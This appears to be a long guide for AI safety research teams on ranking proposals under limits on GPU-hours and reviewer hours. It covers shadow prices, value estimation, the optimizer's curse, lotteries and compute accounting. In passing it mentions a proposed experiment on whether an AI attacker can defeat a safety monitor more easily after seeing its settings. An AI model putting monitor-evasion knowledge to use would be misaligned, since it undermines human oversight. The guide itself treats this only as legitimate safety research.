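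Suppose a plan partly funds three projects under two resource limits. The team can change the three shares slightly without changing its total use of either resource, because the three shares have to satisfy only two equations. If one such change lowers the plan's value, the opposite change raises it. The team can therefore keep adjusting the shares, without lowering the plan's value, until one of the three projects is fully funded or dropped. It can repeat this as long as there are more partly funded projects than binding limits. Limits with slack don't count, because small changes can't break them.

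*The use of shadow prices in capital rationing problem* (Baaloudj, 2002) solves the Lorie-Savage example, which has nine projects and budgets of 50 and 20 for the two periods. The relaxed plan runs four projects in full, 97 per cent of a fifth and 4.5 per cent of a sixth, and is worth 70.27. (The article labels the smallest share as project 5, but the budgets balance only if it is project 7.) Rounding the 97 per cent up and dropping the 4.5 per cent gives a set that costs 48 in the first period and 20 in the second, and is worth 70. No set of whole projects can be worth more, because every project's value is a whole number and the total cannot exceed 70.27.

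Rounding is common practice. Holm (1984), in *Dual Price Function vs. Dual Prices for the Capital Budgeting Problem*, notes that capital budgeting problems normally require whole projects, but that people solve them as ordinary linear programmes and then adjust the answer by inspection. This is very safe for a queue of hundreds of small proposals, because dropping the two part-funded ones loses little. If the queue has a few large proposals, the team should also compare the rounded plan with each part-funded project run alone. The relaxed plan is worth no more than the fully funded projects plus the full values of the two part-funded ones, so the best of the three options achieves at least a third of the optimum, provided each project fits within the limits alone. The same argument gave at least half of the optimum when there was one limit.

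Exact methods need more computation as the number of limits grows. *An Iterated Dual Substitution Approach for Binary Integer Programming Problems* (2020) describes the problem as much harder than the ordinary knapsack even with two limits. The dynamic programming table needs a column for every combination of GPU-hours and reviewer hours. For the five proposals, that means about 4,800 columns instead of about 60, which a computer can still handle easily. But with seven limits of 100 units each, the table would have about 100 trillion columns, and the team would need other methods.

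A score would be most useful when many resources are limited, but it also becomes less informative then. *Randomized heuristic repair for large-scale multidimensional knapsack problem* notes that as the number of limits grows, many items have scores too close to tell apart. The score still identifies the clearly strong and clearly weak proposals, but it leaves a larger group in the middle for a solver or a committee to decide.

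### Where shadow prices mislead

*Linear Programming complements*, part of the documentation for the TIMES energy-planning model, defines a shadow price in terms of an infinitesimal change in a limit. A research manager is more likely to ask about larger changes, such as 20 extra reviewer hours or another senior researcher.

At the shadow price of 6/13 of a point per reviewer hour, 20 more hours should add 9.2 points. But if the team can only run whole projects, those hours go unused, because B, C and E remain the best set. The total doesn't rise until the team has 38 more hours, or 115 in all, when D fits and adds 24 points. The shadow price therefore overstates the gain from the first 20 hours and understates the gain from all 38, which it puts at 17.5 points.

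The same thing happens with leftover capacity. Suppose a small replication is worth 5 points and needs exactly the 2 thousand GPU-hours and 10 reviewer hours that B, C and E leave unused. Its fees are 6.46 points, so its score is 0.77 and the price rule would reject it. The team should still run it, bringing the total to 111 points, because nothing else in the queue can use that capacity.

Scores near 1 can also make a decision look closer than it is. E scores 1.08, so a small error in its value would change the relaxed plan. With whole projects, though, E's value could fall from 36 to 14 before another set, A and D, became as good.

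Prices can also change partway through an adjustment, even when projects are divisible. In the Lorie-Savage example, an extra unit of money is worth 1.86 in the second period and 0.14 in the first, so moving money to the second period should increase total value. Baaloudj moves 0.16 units and gains slightly less than the initial prices imply, because the second-period price drops to 0.96 after about 0.154 units.

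*Shadow Prices*, an article for managers and instructors, warns that people who build their own linear programming models are apt to misuse the prices, and that the costly errors are mostly unwarranted capital investments. It recommends ranging analysis, which finds how far a limit can move before the price changes. This would have caught the problem in Baaloudj's example, but it wouldn't help the research team. In the relaxed problem, the price of a reviewer hour stays at 6/13 from about 67 hours to 115, so the range looks reassuring, but the first 20 extra hours are still worth nothing in the original problem.

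Economists have looked for prices that work with indivisible projects. *Integer programming and pricing revisited* (Williams, 1997) describes one of the earliest attempts, by Ralph Gomory and William Baumol in 1960, along with later corrections and a more general version. A team with a spreadsheet will find it simpler to solve the whole-project problem with and without the extra capacity and compare the totals.

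*Solution of the Lorie-Savage and Similar Integer Programming Problems* observes that budget limits are usually less binding than the problem statement indicates. Limits on other resources are often flexible too. A team with 112 reviewer hours could probably find three more to make room for D. A team with 77 would need almost 50% more, which is a real shortage.

### Market price and internal price

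In the opening example, the team priced a reviewer hour at $150 and a GPU-hour at $3. At those prices, one reviewer hour costs as much as 50 GPU-hours, but the shadow prices under the two limits make it worth 500.

The difference changes the ranking. Ranking the five proposals by value per dollar gives the order D, B, C, E, A, the same as the GPU ranking, because computing makes up most of the cost. The team would start with D, which looks cheap at $13,200, and spend most of its reviewer time on it. If it then skipped any proposal that didn't fit, it would end with D, C and E, worth 90 points, 16 fewer than the best set.

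A resource's market price reflects what other buyers will pay for it, while its shadow price depends on what the organisation could do with a little more of it, given its other limits and the projects in its queue. If the organisation could buy and sell both resources instantly at market prices, it would buy more of whichever gave the greater gain per dollar until the gains were equal, and the shadow prices would then have the same ratio as the market prices. In the Lorie-Savage example, Baaloudj moves money to the second period until the gap between the shadow prices narrows from 1.86 and 0.14 to 0.67 and 0.56. This raises the total from 70.27 to about 72.15 without any new money.

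Many things can prevent that kind of trade. The firm may be unable to raise the money, which the textbook *Capital Budgeting* calls hard capital rationing. The same book notes that firms also reject viable projects because they lack particular types of labour or raw material. Senior researchers are an example, since a new one takes months to recruit and longer to learn the team's work. The team may not be allowed to resell its reserved chips. *Capital Budgeting in the Decentralized Firm* studies a company in which divisions decide which projects they want but only headquarters can reach outside capital markets, so a division can be unable to borrow even when it has an excellent use for the money.

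Market prices still matter when the organisation considers buying more of a resource. At $150 an hour, the 38 reviewer hours needed for D would cost $5,700 and add 24 points. Spending the same amount on 1,900 GPU-hours would add no points.

### When one resource is enough

Most of this is unnecessary if only one limit binds. The team can rank by the resource it thinks is scarcest, choose a set, and total the other resources that set needs. If the best set under one limit also satisfies the others, it is the best set under all of them, because adding a limit can only rule sets out. For the five proposals, the team can rely on the GPU ranking if it has at least 115 reviewer hours, and on the reviewer ranking if it has at least 120 thousand GPU-hours.

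Ranking by one resource also works when all the projects use the resources in roughly the same proportions. If every proposal needed one reviewer hour for each thousand GPU-hours, the score would be V / ((λ + μ)G), which gives the same order as V/G at any prices. The proportions differ widely among the five proposals. A uses 6,000 GPU-hours for each reviewer hour, while D uses about 42. Reviewer time accounts for 8 per cent of A's fees and 92 per cent of D's.

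Ranking by value per dollar can also make sense when a firm has only a hazy idea of its future capital or opportunities. McGraw Hill accepts that the method's simplicity may then outweigh its limitations. This justification is weaker when the team knows its resource limits and is unsure only of the projects' values, because it can still see that a set needing 115 reviewer hours won't fit into 77.

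A team can account for both limits without solving an optimisation problem by expressing each project's needs as shares of the limits, adding the shares, and dividing the project's value by the total. B, for example, needs 16 per cent of the GPU-hours and 52 per cent of the reviewer hours, so its value of 40 is divided by 0.68. This ranks the projects B, C, E, A, D, and the first three are the best set. However, the method penalises projects for using any resource, even one the team has in excess, so resources that are not scarce should be left out of the sum.

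## Estimating what a proposal is worth

The earlier examples gave a value for each of the five proposals. In a real research queue, proposals have only descriptions, so someone has to estimate each proposal's value before the team can divide it by GPU-hours or reviewer hours. Estimating the value is probably the least reliable step in the procedure.

### What goes into the value

A result has value if it leads somebody to act differently and better. That suggests splitting the estimate into four parts:

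value = importance × chance of a usable answer × chance that the answer changes a decision × share that would not have happened anyway.

Importance is the gain if the decision changes. The decision could be a lab's choice of safeguard, a regulator's choice of test, or another team's choice to abandon a line of research. Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the chance of changing a decision is the chance given that the project produces a usable answer.

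Proposal E, the monitor benchmark, was worth 36 points. Suppose a lab is about to deploy a particular monitor, and replacing it would be worth 200 points if it turns out to be bad. The team sees a 75 per cent chance that the benchmark will give a clear verdict, and a 40 per cent chance that a clear verdict will make the lab switch. It also thinks that somebody else would have found the problem in time in 40 per cent of those cases, so it counts only the other 60 per cent. The value is 200 × 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 36 points.

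Much of this value can come from negative results. In the example, there is a 25 per cent chance that the benchmark produces nothing usable, a 45 per cent chance that the monitor passes and the lab carries on as planned, and a 30 per cent chance that the monitor fails and the lab switches. All 36 points come from the case where the monitor fails. A team that scored proposals by their chance of good news would count that case against the proposal.

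A negative result is useful if the experiment was well run. If it shows that a training method doesn't work, other teams can stop trying that method. Nobody learns much from a project that failed because the code had a bug or the sample was too small. Good design can make an informative negative result more likely than a failed project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of how well people and AI models judge safety proposals, reproduces a proposal designed this way. The experiment would test whether an AI system can attack a monitor more effectively after seeing how the monitor behaves. In one version, the researchers would give the attacker the monitor's true settings. If even that didn't help, the answer would clearly be no, at least for that kind of attack.

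Splitting the estimate into four factors lets people see what they disagree about. Two researchers who give the same proposal 10 points and 90 points may agree about its importance and differ only on whether any lab would act on the result, which they could ask a lab. The estimate is still imprecise. If each of the four factors is typically 1.5 times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.25.

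### Looking for a common unit

Points work for ranking only if everyone means the same thing by them, so people have looked for a more concrete unit. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models of training programmes, workshops and prizes that measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is roughly a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attacks). The models convert other work into this unit by weighting it for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of the topic. The benefit of a programme is the expected number of these years with it minus the expected number without it.

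In these models, a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, cost $5,200 and produced 150 quality-adjusted research years, or 29,000 per million dollars. A workshop at the same conference cost $110,000 and produced 360 years, or 3,300 per million dollars. Atlas, a student programme, cost $9 million and produced 43 years, or 4.7 per million dollars. The social event produced about 6,000 times as many years per dollar as Atlas.

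A proposal's estimated value depends heavily on its relevance weight. The models include a hypothetical prize for research on making AI systems averse to power. It copies a real competition on detecting trojans (hidden malicious behaviour in a model), but has $15,000 less in awards and a more relevant topic. Its estimated value is 490 years, compared with 26 for the real competition. Smaller awards can hardly explain the increase, so the nearly nineteenfold difference must come from a judgement about relevance.

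In the same models, research done a year from now is worth 20 per cent less than research done today, mainly because early work can draw others into a young field. This gives a rough way to set the last of the four factors. If another team would produce the same result a year later, the project deserves credit for about a fifth of its value. Some people dispute the rate because they expect later research to be more useful, since it can use more advanced models, and so they see little to gain from being early.

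An informal survey instead estimated the dollar value of adding a researcher. It asked people with experience in alignment, and especially in making grants for it, to compare various goods with one extra graduate of a programme like MATS, which trains alignment researchers. The organiser dropped 11 of the 61 responses, mostly for failing a comprehension check. One of the goods was $1 million for a capable grantmaker, and the median value implied by the answers was $125,000 per added researcher.

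The individual answers ranged widely. One commenter estimated that the real cost of adding a MATS place was $20,000 to $25,000, compared with the organiser's rounded figure of $100,000. Another replied that an extra graduate would be weaker than a typical one, and that the training people get before MATS also costs money. The first commenter also thought that researchers who fit the same description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If that is even roughly right, the price of an average researcher is a very poor guide to what a particular project is worth.

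A more basic problem with both units is that they count research effort, which is an input. They can help a funder compare a workshop with a fellowship, but they would give almost the same value to two proposals that each take one researcher a year, unless the relevance weight separated them. Setting that weight would require estimating what each proposal is worth, which was the original problem.

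Ranking by value per unit works with any measure of value on which 40 is worth twice as much as 20, but most rating scales don't have this property. On the five-point scale in *TASTE*, 1 is a typical AI-written idea, 3 is what a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 is the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Suppose a proposal rated 5 needs 12 reviewer hours and one rated 2 needs 4. Dividing ratings by hours gives 0.42 and 0.5, so the weaker proposal ranks first. But if an idea rated 5 is worth ten times as much as one rated 2, the stronger proposal produces more than three times as much value per hour.

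A team can estimate the value of proposals by choosing a finished project that everyone on the team knows, assigning it 40 points, and asking whether each proposal is worth half as much, the same, or twice as much.

### How far experts agree

*TASTE* is the most direct evidence on how well people can make such judgements about alignment research. It measures one part of research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Baig and colleagues began with 93 human-written proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, infer questions that might have prompted the proposals, then write new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of filtering left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

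Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed the proposals with a partner and revised the ratings. Baig and colleagues compared these ratings with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. The table shows how often the two sides preferred the same proposal, by how confident the first researcher was, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

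| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was higher after discussion only among people who said they were confident, and their judgements made up 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. The headline rise from 53 to 68 per cent compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident ones after it. A team that adds a meeting to its selection process and keeps everyone's ratings may gain nothing.

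Agreement was also higher when the first researcher rated two proposals further apart. Among confident judgements after discussion, agreement on proposals written for different questions was 64 per cent overall and 79 per cent when those ratings differed by at least two points.

Transcripts of the discussions give some idea why people disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21 per cent, they put different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17 per cent of cases, and in 9 per cent one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Clearer proposals and a literature check would remove some of this disagreement, but people who expect different results from a technique will still disagree after reading carefully.

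### Whether AI models can do the judging

Baig and colleagues turned the clearest judgements into a test for AI models. They kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had rated the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. Other researchers' ratings matched that researcher's preference 77 per cent of the time.

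That figure comes from pairs selected for being easy to tell apart, so it is much too optimistic for two random proposals in a queue. It also depends heavily on two of the ten researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92 preferred choices.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. The others ranged from 41 to 59 per cent, which is consistent with guessing. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting, so longer reasoning seems to have helped.

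Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A team that uses a model to rank proposals should at least run every comparison in both orders and leave out the brief that prompted the proposals.

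Adding examples of the researchers' past ratings to the models' instructions had mixed effects. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose from 59 to 66 per cent, while Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 51 to 41 per cent. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, which may help predict that researcher's opinion but are a poor way to find good research.

The comparison with humans was not quite even. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers could talk to a partner and revise their ratings, while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and thought this too little for a considered opinion. Leaving out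 the four most repeated proposals also narrows the gap. On the remaining 52 pairs, human agreement is about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scores 62 per cent.

Baig and colleagues also tested nine models released in the weeks after Fable 5, but these did not close the gap, scoring between 46 and 59 per cent. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten points, so a result below chance doesn't prove that a model's taste is the reverse of the researchers'. Models do better when somebody else has picked the problem. Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments for a problem it was given.

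### Whether the scores predict results

Nobody ran the projects in *TASTE*, so the benchmark measures agreement and cannot show whether the researchers were right. Ten people with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Citations are an alternative measure of success. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) uses the speed at which papers gather them. Citations are plentiful and need no panel of experts, but they favor fashionable topics, and a safety result that changes one lab's plans may collect very few.

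Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well experts in natural language processing could predict which of two machine learning ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while a language model trained on past results was right 64.4 per cent of the time. A team with good records of finished experiments may therefore be able to train a useful predictor, at least for projects with a measurable outcome.

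Proposals can also look better on paper than they turn out to be. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out ideas written by people and by language models, and other experts then reviewed the results. Scores for the AI-written ideas fell much further after execution than scores for the human ideas, which ended up ahead on many measures. If the written quality of proposals from AI research agents overstates their value by more than it does for human proposals, the team should mark down the AI proposals separately.

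Grant agencies have struggled for decades to estimate what a proposal is worth. Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*). All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had to separate good applications from slightly better ones. Proposals that vary more in quality should be easier to rank.

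The scores of whole panels predict a project's output to some extent. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from the same agency. Among funded projects, a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed these data and found that, among applications in the top fifth, the scores were a poor guide to which projects would be more productive. The two findings are compatible because panels can sort proposals roughly even though their finer distinctions near the top mean little. A research organisation with many good proposals is choosing mostly among those near the top.

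### Why the top of the list disappoints

When estimates are noisy, the proposal with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

When a team picks the proposal with the highest estimate, that estimate is on average at least as high as the proposal's true value. To see why, let M be the true value of the best proposal in the queue. The estimate for that proposal is M on average, and the highest estimate in the queue is never lower, so the highest estimate is at least M on average. No proposal is worth more than M, so the chosen proposal's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors sometimes lead the team to pick a less valuable one.

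Suppose a queue has 20 proposals, each with a true value of 40 points, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest estimate will average about 77. The team will think that proposal is exceptional, but it will be worth only 40 points. For the same reason, the estimate for the social event at the top of the field-building table deserves some suspicion, although the event might still be the best option there.

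The usual correction is to move each estimate towards what the team would have expected before reading the proposal. This is called shrinkage. If m is that prior mean, s the estimate and r its reliability, then

adjusted value = m + r(s − m).

Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in estimates that comes from real differences in value, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the true values have variance T and the errors have variance E, then r = T/(T + E).

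Suppose past projects were worth 40 points on average. A speculative proposal has an estimate of 100 with a reliability of 0.3, so its adjusted value is 40 + 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 58. A better understood proposal has an estimate of 60 with a reliability of 0.8, so its adjusted value is 40 + 0.8 × (60 − 40) = 56. The adjustment reduces the gap between them from 40 points to 2. If true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the chance that the speculative proposal is worth more is about 54 per cent.

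Dividing by reviewer hours can then reverse the order. If the speculative proposal needs 10 hours and the other needs 8, the raw estimates give 10 and 7.5 points per hour, but the adjusted values give 5.8 and 7.

Reliability is hard to guess, but agreement between raters gives a rough figure. If ratings are normally distributed and the raters are equally reliable, two raters will order a random pair the same way with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their reliability. The 53 per cent agreement in *TASTE* corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, and the 68 per cent to about 0.54. With a prior mean of 40, an estimate of 100 becomes 45 in the first case and 72 in the second. If four raters each have a reliability of 0.09, their average has a reliability of about 0.28. These figures probably overstate how accurate the ratings are, because raters also agree when they make the same mistakes.

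The prior mean should also suit the size of the project. Suppose two proposals both have a reliability of 0.3. One has an estimate of 100 and needs 10 reviewer hours, and the other has an estimate of 30 and needs 4, so they start at 10 and 7.5 points per hour. Shrinking both estimates towards 40 gives 58 and 37, or 5.8 and 9.25 points per hour, and the small proposal overtakes the large one. This happens partly because the adjustment raised the small proposal's value to nearly that of an average project, which may be much larger. The team should use separate prior means for small and large projects. Otherwise, the noisier its estimates are, the more the ranking will favour proposals that need few reviewer hours.

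Shrinkage corrects for doubt about the estimate, not for risk in the project. A project with a well-established 5 per cent chance of producing 1,000 points is worth 50 points and needs no correction, but one whose chance of success could be anywhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent does. Teams that penalise every risky project will reject good ones along with those whose value was poorly estimated.

Adding more proposals makes the inflation worse. Suppose true values again have a prior mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and all estimates have a reliability of 0.3. In a queue of 20, the highest estimate averages about 108, and the proposal behind it is worth about 60. In a queue of 100, the highest estimate averages about 132, but the proposal is worth only about 67. The longer queue is still better by about 7 points, before counting the time people spend reading it, but the estimates overstate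 that gain as 24 points.

### Bands and lotteries

The standard argument for using such scores, even though they are noisy, is that any selection implies a score. A director who approves one proposal and rejects another has in effect judged the first to be a better use of the resource, and writing the score down at least lets other people challenge it.

This reply correctly shows that a team can't avoid ranking its proposals, but it doesn't show that detailed scoring ranks them better than a quick judgement. Written scores also take time and tempt proposers to exaggerate.

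A stronger argument for scoring is that even poor estimates help when the team can be selective. Suppose a team funds a fifth of a long queue of proposals that all need the same amount of the scarcest resource, and their values have the same prior mean of 40 points and standard deviation of 20. Choosing at random gives an average of 40 points per project. Choosing by estimates with a reliability of 0.09 gives about 48, and with a reliability of 0.3 about 55. These gains are worth having if scoring takes little effort and the errors don't consistently favour the wrong kind of project.

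The experts in *TASTE* agreed much more often about two-point gaps than about smaller ones, so the evidence doesn't support fine distinctions. A team should probably sort proposals into a few wide bands, for example worth 10, 20, 40 or 80 points, and divide each proposal's band value by the amount of the scarcest resource it needs. That amount is usually easier to estimate than value, so it can separate many proposals in the same band. Near the edge of a band, a small change of opinion can double a proposal's assigned value, so reviewers should spend their remaining time on those cases.

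Some proposals will still be nearly tied at the cut-off. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, resampled panel members' scores to estimate how many Australian health grants depended on the luck of the panel. Of 2,705 applications, 9 per cent always won funding, 61 per cent never did, and 29 per cent won in some resamples but not others.

A lottery is a reasonable way to settle that middle group. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has chosen at random among eligible applications for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots among applications too close to the funding line to separate. In both cases reviewers still screen out the weak applications. A lottery over the whole queue would discard any information the scores contain.

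Drawing lots saves the time people would spend arguing over a difference of two points, and it prevents a bias shared by the reviewers from deciding every close call. It doesn't find better projects than a ranking with some signal would, so it works best when another hour of review is unlikely to change the order or would be better spent elsewhere. If a quick check could settle the matter, such as asking a lab whether it would act on the result, the team should do that first.

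A lottery also produces unusually good evidence about the scoring. The winning and losing proposals differ only by chance, so a team can later check which of their questions other groups answered anyway, compare the two sets, and estimate how much its own work added. After a few rounds, this would give the team a better estimate of the last of the four factors than anyone's guess.

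## Counting the GPU-hours a proposal will use

Ranking proposals requires estimating each project's GPU-hours before the project starts, when the proposer knows the planned experiments but not the bugs, restarts and extra tests that will follow. A cluster can record the actual total almost exactly, but only once the project has finished.

### What belongs in the count

The count should include all the GPU-hours the team would save by rejecting the proposal. That means pilot runs, hyperparameter searches (trying different training settings), failed and repeated runs, evaluation, and any AI agents that run on the team's own chips. Hours the team has already used don't count, because rejecting the proposal wouldn't recover them.

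The runs that end up in a paper can be a small part of the total. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes AI agents doing computational materials science, gives a total of about 970 GPU-hours for 191 runs, including restarts and tests of the settings. Only 58 of those runs supplied the reported results. If the runs were about equally long, a forecast that counted only those 58 would have been about 295 GPU-hours, less than a third of the actual total.

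Multiplying the number of runs by the length of a typical run can also give a badly wrong estimate. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks. The median substantial run took about 2.5 hours, but a few large validation runs dominated the total.

A cap on the number of experiments can leave out the GPU-hours used by failures. *RecRSI* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets agents complete up to 12 training runs while searching for better recommendation algorithms. A candidate that fails its initial checks doesn't count toward the 12, although the system records the resources it used. A GPU-hour budget has to include both failed candidates and completed runs.

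Whether to count inference, the computing a trained model needs to produce its output, depends on where it runs. If the team buys it from an AI company, it costs money but leaves the team's own chips free. If the agents run on the same cluster as the experiments, their hours belong in the count. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) reports that five fairly small models, run on its own hardware, processed between 2.3 and 4.0 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per GPU-hour. Qwen3-8B handled about a third fewer tokens than Devstral Small but used more GPU time, probably because it wrote more than five times as much output.

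Running the agents is often a small part of a campaign's cost. In *Athanor* (2026), a four-day campaign of experiments on improving a trained model, inference cost $1,074, or 9 per cent of the total. The share is higher when experiments are small. *AlphaLab* (2026) reports that a campaign costs roughly $120 to $200 for tokens and $100 to $600 for GPU time. It gives the GPU time as 12 to 48 hours, but the machine had four H100s and the dollar figures are only consistent with using all four each hour, so the campaigns took about 48 to 192 GPU-hours.

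Records of past projects are a poor basis for forecasting GPU-hours if they omit inference. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that unless a project discloses its budget, nobody can tell whether a result came from the method or from a larger budget.

### Hours held, hours busy and hours needed

A project can reserve a GPU without using it. *AIProver* (2026), a study of AI systems that write formal proofs, reserved two H100s for three days per system and counted the full 144 GPU-hours for each, even though some runs finished sooner. *TasteVal*, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, counts only the time when the GPU registers as active. In *Athanor*, jobs held the GPUs for 93 per cent of the available hours, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75 per cent.

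A busy GPU may be doing unnecessary work. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, found that AI research agents used 52 per cent of their GPU time for work the answer needed and 22 per cent for work it didn't, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26 per cent. Telling the agents to finish faster or to keep every GPU busy did not fix this, and neither did a job scheduler. A combination of prompts and ordinary code removed over 80 per cent of the extra time the agents took to reach an answer. The experiments ran on a simulated GPU that replayed recorded runs, so the saving on a live cluster could differ.

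To rank proposals, the team should count the hours each one makes a chip unavailable to others. That is the whole time the proposal holds the chip, unless the cluster can lend idle chips to other jobs, in which case it is only the time the chip is busy. The 52 per cent figure is more useful for deciding whether to improve the agents. If a fix cuts every project's hours by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same but more projects fit in the available GPU-hours.

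### Converting between chip models

If proposals would run on different chips, the team needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses it to add up the capacity of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, for a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

A single exchange rate between chips can mislead a research team, because the relative speed of two chips depends on the job. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to the processor. A job limited by bandwidth, as much inference is, gains more from an H200 than one limited by arithmetic. *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an operation on one type of chip can do more work than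 an operation on another, and that some designs don't use the kind of off-chip memory whose bandwidth people usually compare.

The safest way to convert GPU-hours between chips is to run a short sample of the planned job on both. If the sample takes 10 hours on an H100 and 8 on an H200, each H100-hour counts as 0.8 H200-hours for that job. If the job doesn't fit in the smaller chip's memory, no conversion rate exists, and the two kinds of chip are separate resources, each with its own limit and shadow price.

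### A log for every job

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a format for recording compute use that a research team could borrow. It is meant to let outsiders check whether AI companies have moved computing away from making models more capable. Each company would keep a database with an entry for every workload. The entry would give the GPU-hours, chip type, time window and user, and classify the workload as research and development, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. Research entries would also identify the code and datasets, the agent that launched the job, and any further jobs or agents that the job started. The company would then convert the hours to a common unit and separately estimate idle capacity, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

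The links between jobs are the most useful part of the format for a team with AI agents. If an agent starts a job that starts 40 others, the team can trace all of them back to one proposal. The format has no field for a proposal, so the team would have to add one.

The table shows a hypothetical log for proposal E, the monitor benchmark, in H200-hours.

| Work | Class in the log | Chip | GPU-hours | H200-hours |
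|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs | Research | H100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Hyperparameter search | Research | H200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Failed and restarted runs | Research | H200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Final runs | Research | H200 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Evaluation | Internal inference | H100 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| AI agents | Internal inference | H200 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Total | | | 31,700 | 30,000 |

E is worth 36 points, so the full count gives 1.2 points per thousand GPU-hours. If the proposer counted only the final runs, E would get 2.1 and rank above proposal C, which has 1.5, only because E's forecast was incomplete.

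### Serial and parallel hours

One GPU running for 40 hours and 40 GPUs running for one hour both use 40 GPU-hours. If each experiment takes an hour on one GPU, a researcher with one GPU can learn from every result before choosing the next experiment. Using 40 GPUs produces all 40 results at once, but the experiments must be chosen in advance. This suits a sweep over known settings and is much worse for a search in which each step depends on the last.

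A large model may not fit on one GPU, so its training run needs many GPUs at the same time. The same number of GPU-hours scattered across the month would be useless for that run.

In the ten-week study, training and queueing took roughly 90 per cent of the elapsed time. The study used 2,400 GPU-hours, an average of fewer than one and a half chips running continuously. More chips could have shortened the queue and allowed more experiments in parallel, but the agent would still have had to wait for each result before building on it. A proposal should therefore include its total GPU-hours, the number of chips it needs at once and its shortest possible duration.

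### How much the experimenter matters

Two researchers working on the same problem can need very different amounts of compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn measure this difference for one part of research taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They define this skill as compute efficiency, so a researcher who matches an expert's score using half the serial compute has twice the expert's taste.

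The benchmark has eight tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. In each run, a model or a human acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A separate AI model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison. The researcher has one H100, with limits of 40 hours of GPU busy time and 120 hours of wall-clock time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They also ran 20 AI models, generally six times per task.

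The score for a run is

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a result ÷ GPU-hours the model needs to reach it.

Two runs rarely finish with equally good results, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final result and counts that run's whole budget as the time it took to get there. In the worked example, the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours and the model first reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The model's later improvement to 1.5 doesn't affect the multiplier. If the model had been weaker, and the expert had passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier would have been 10/40 = 0.25.

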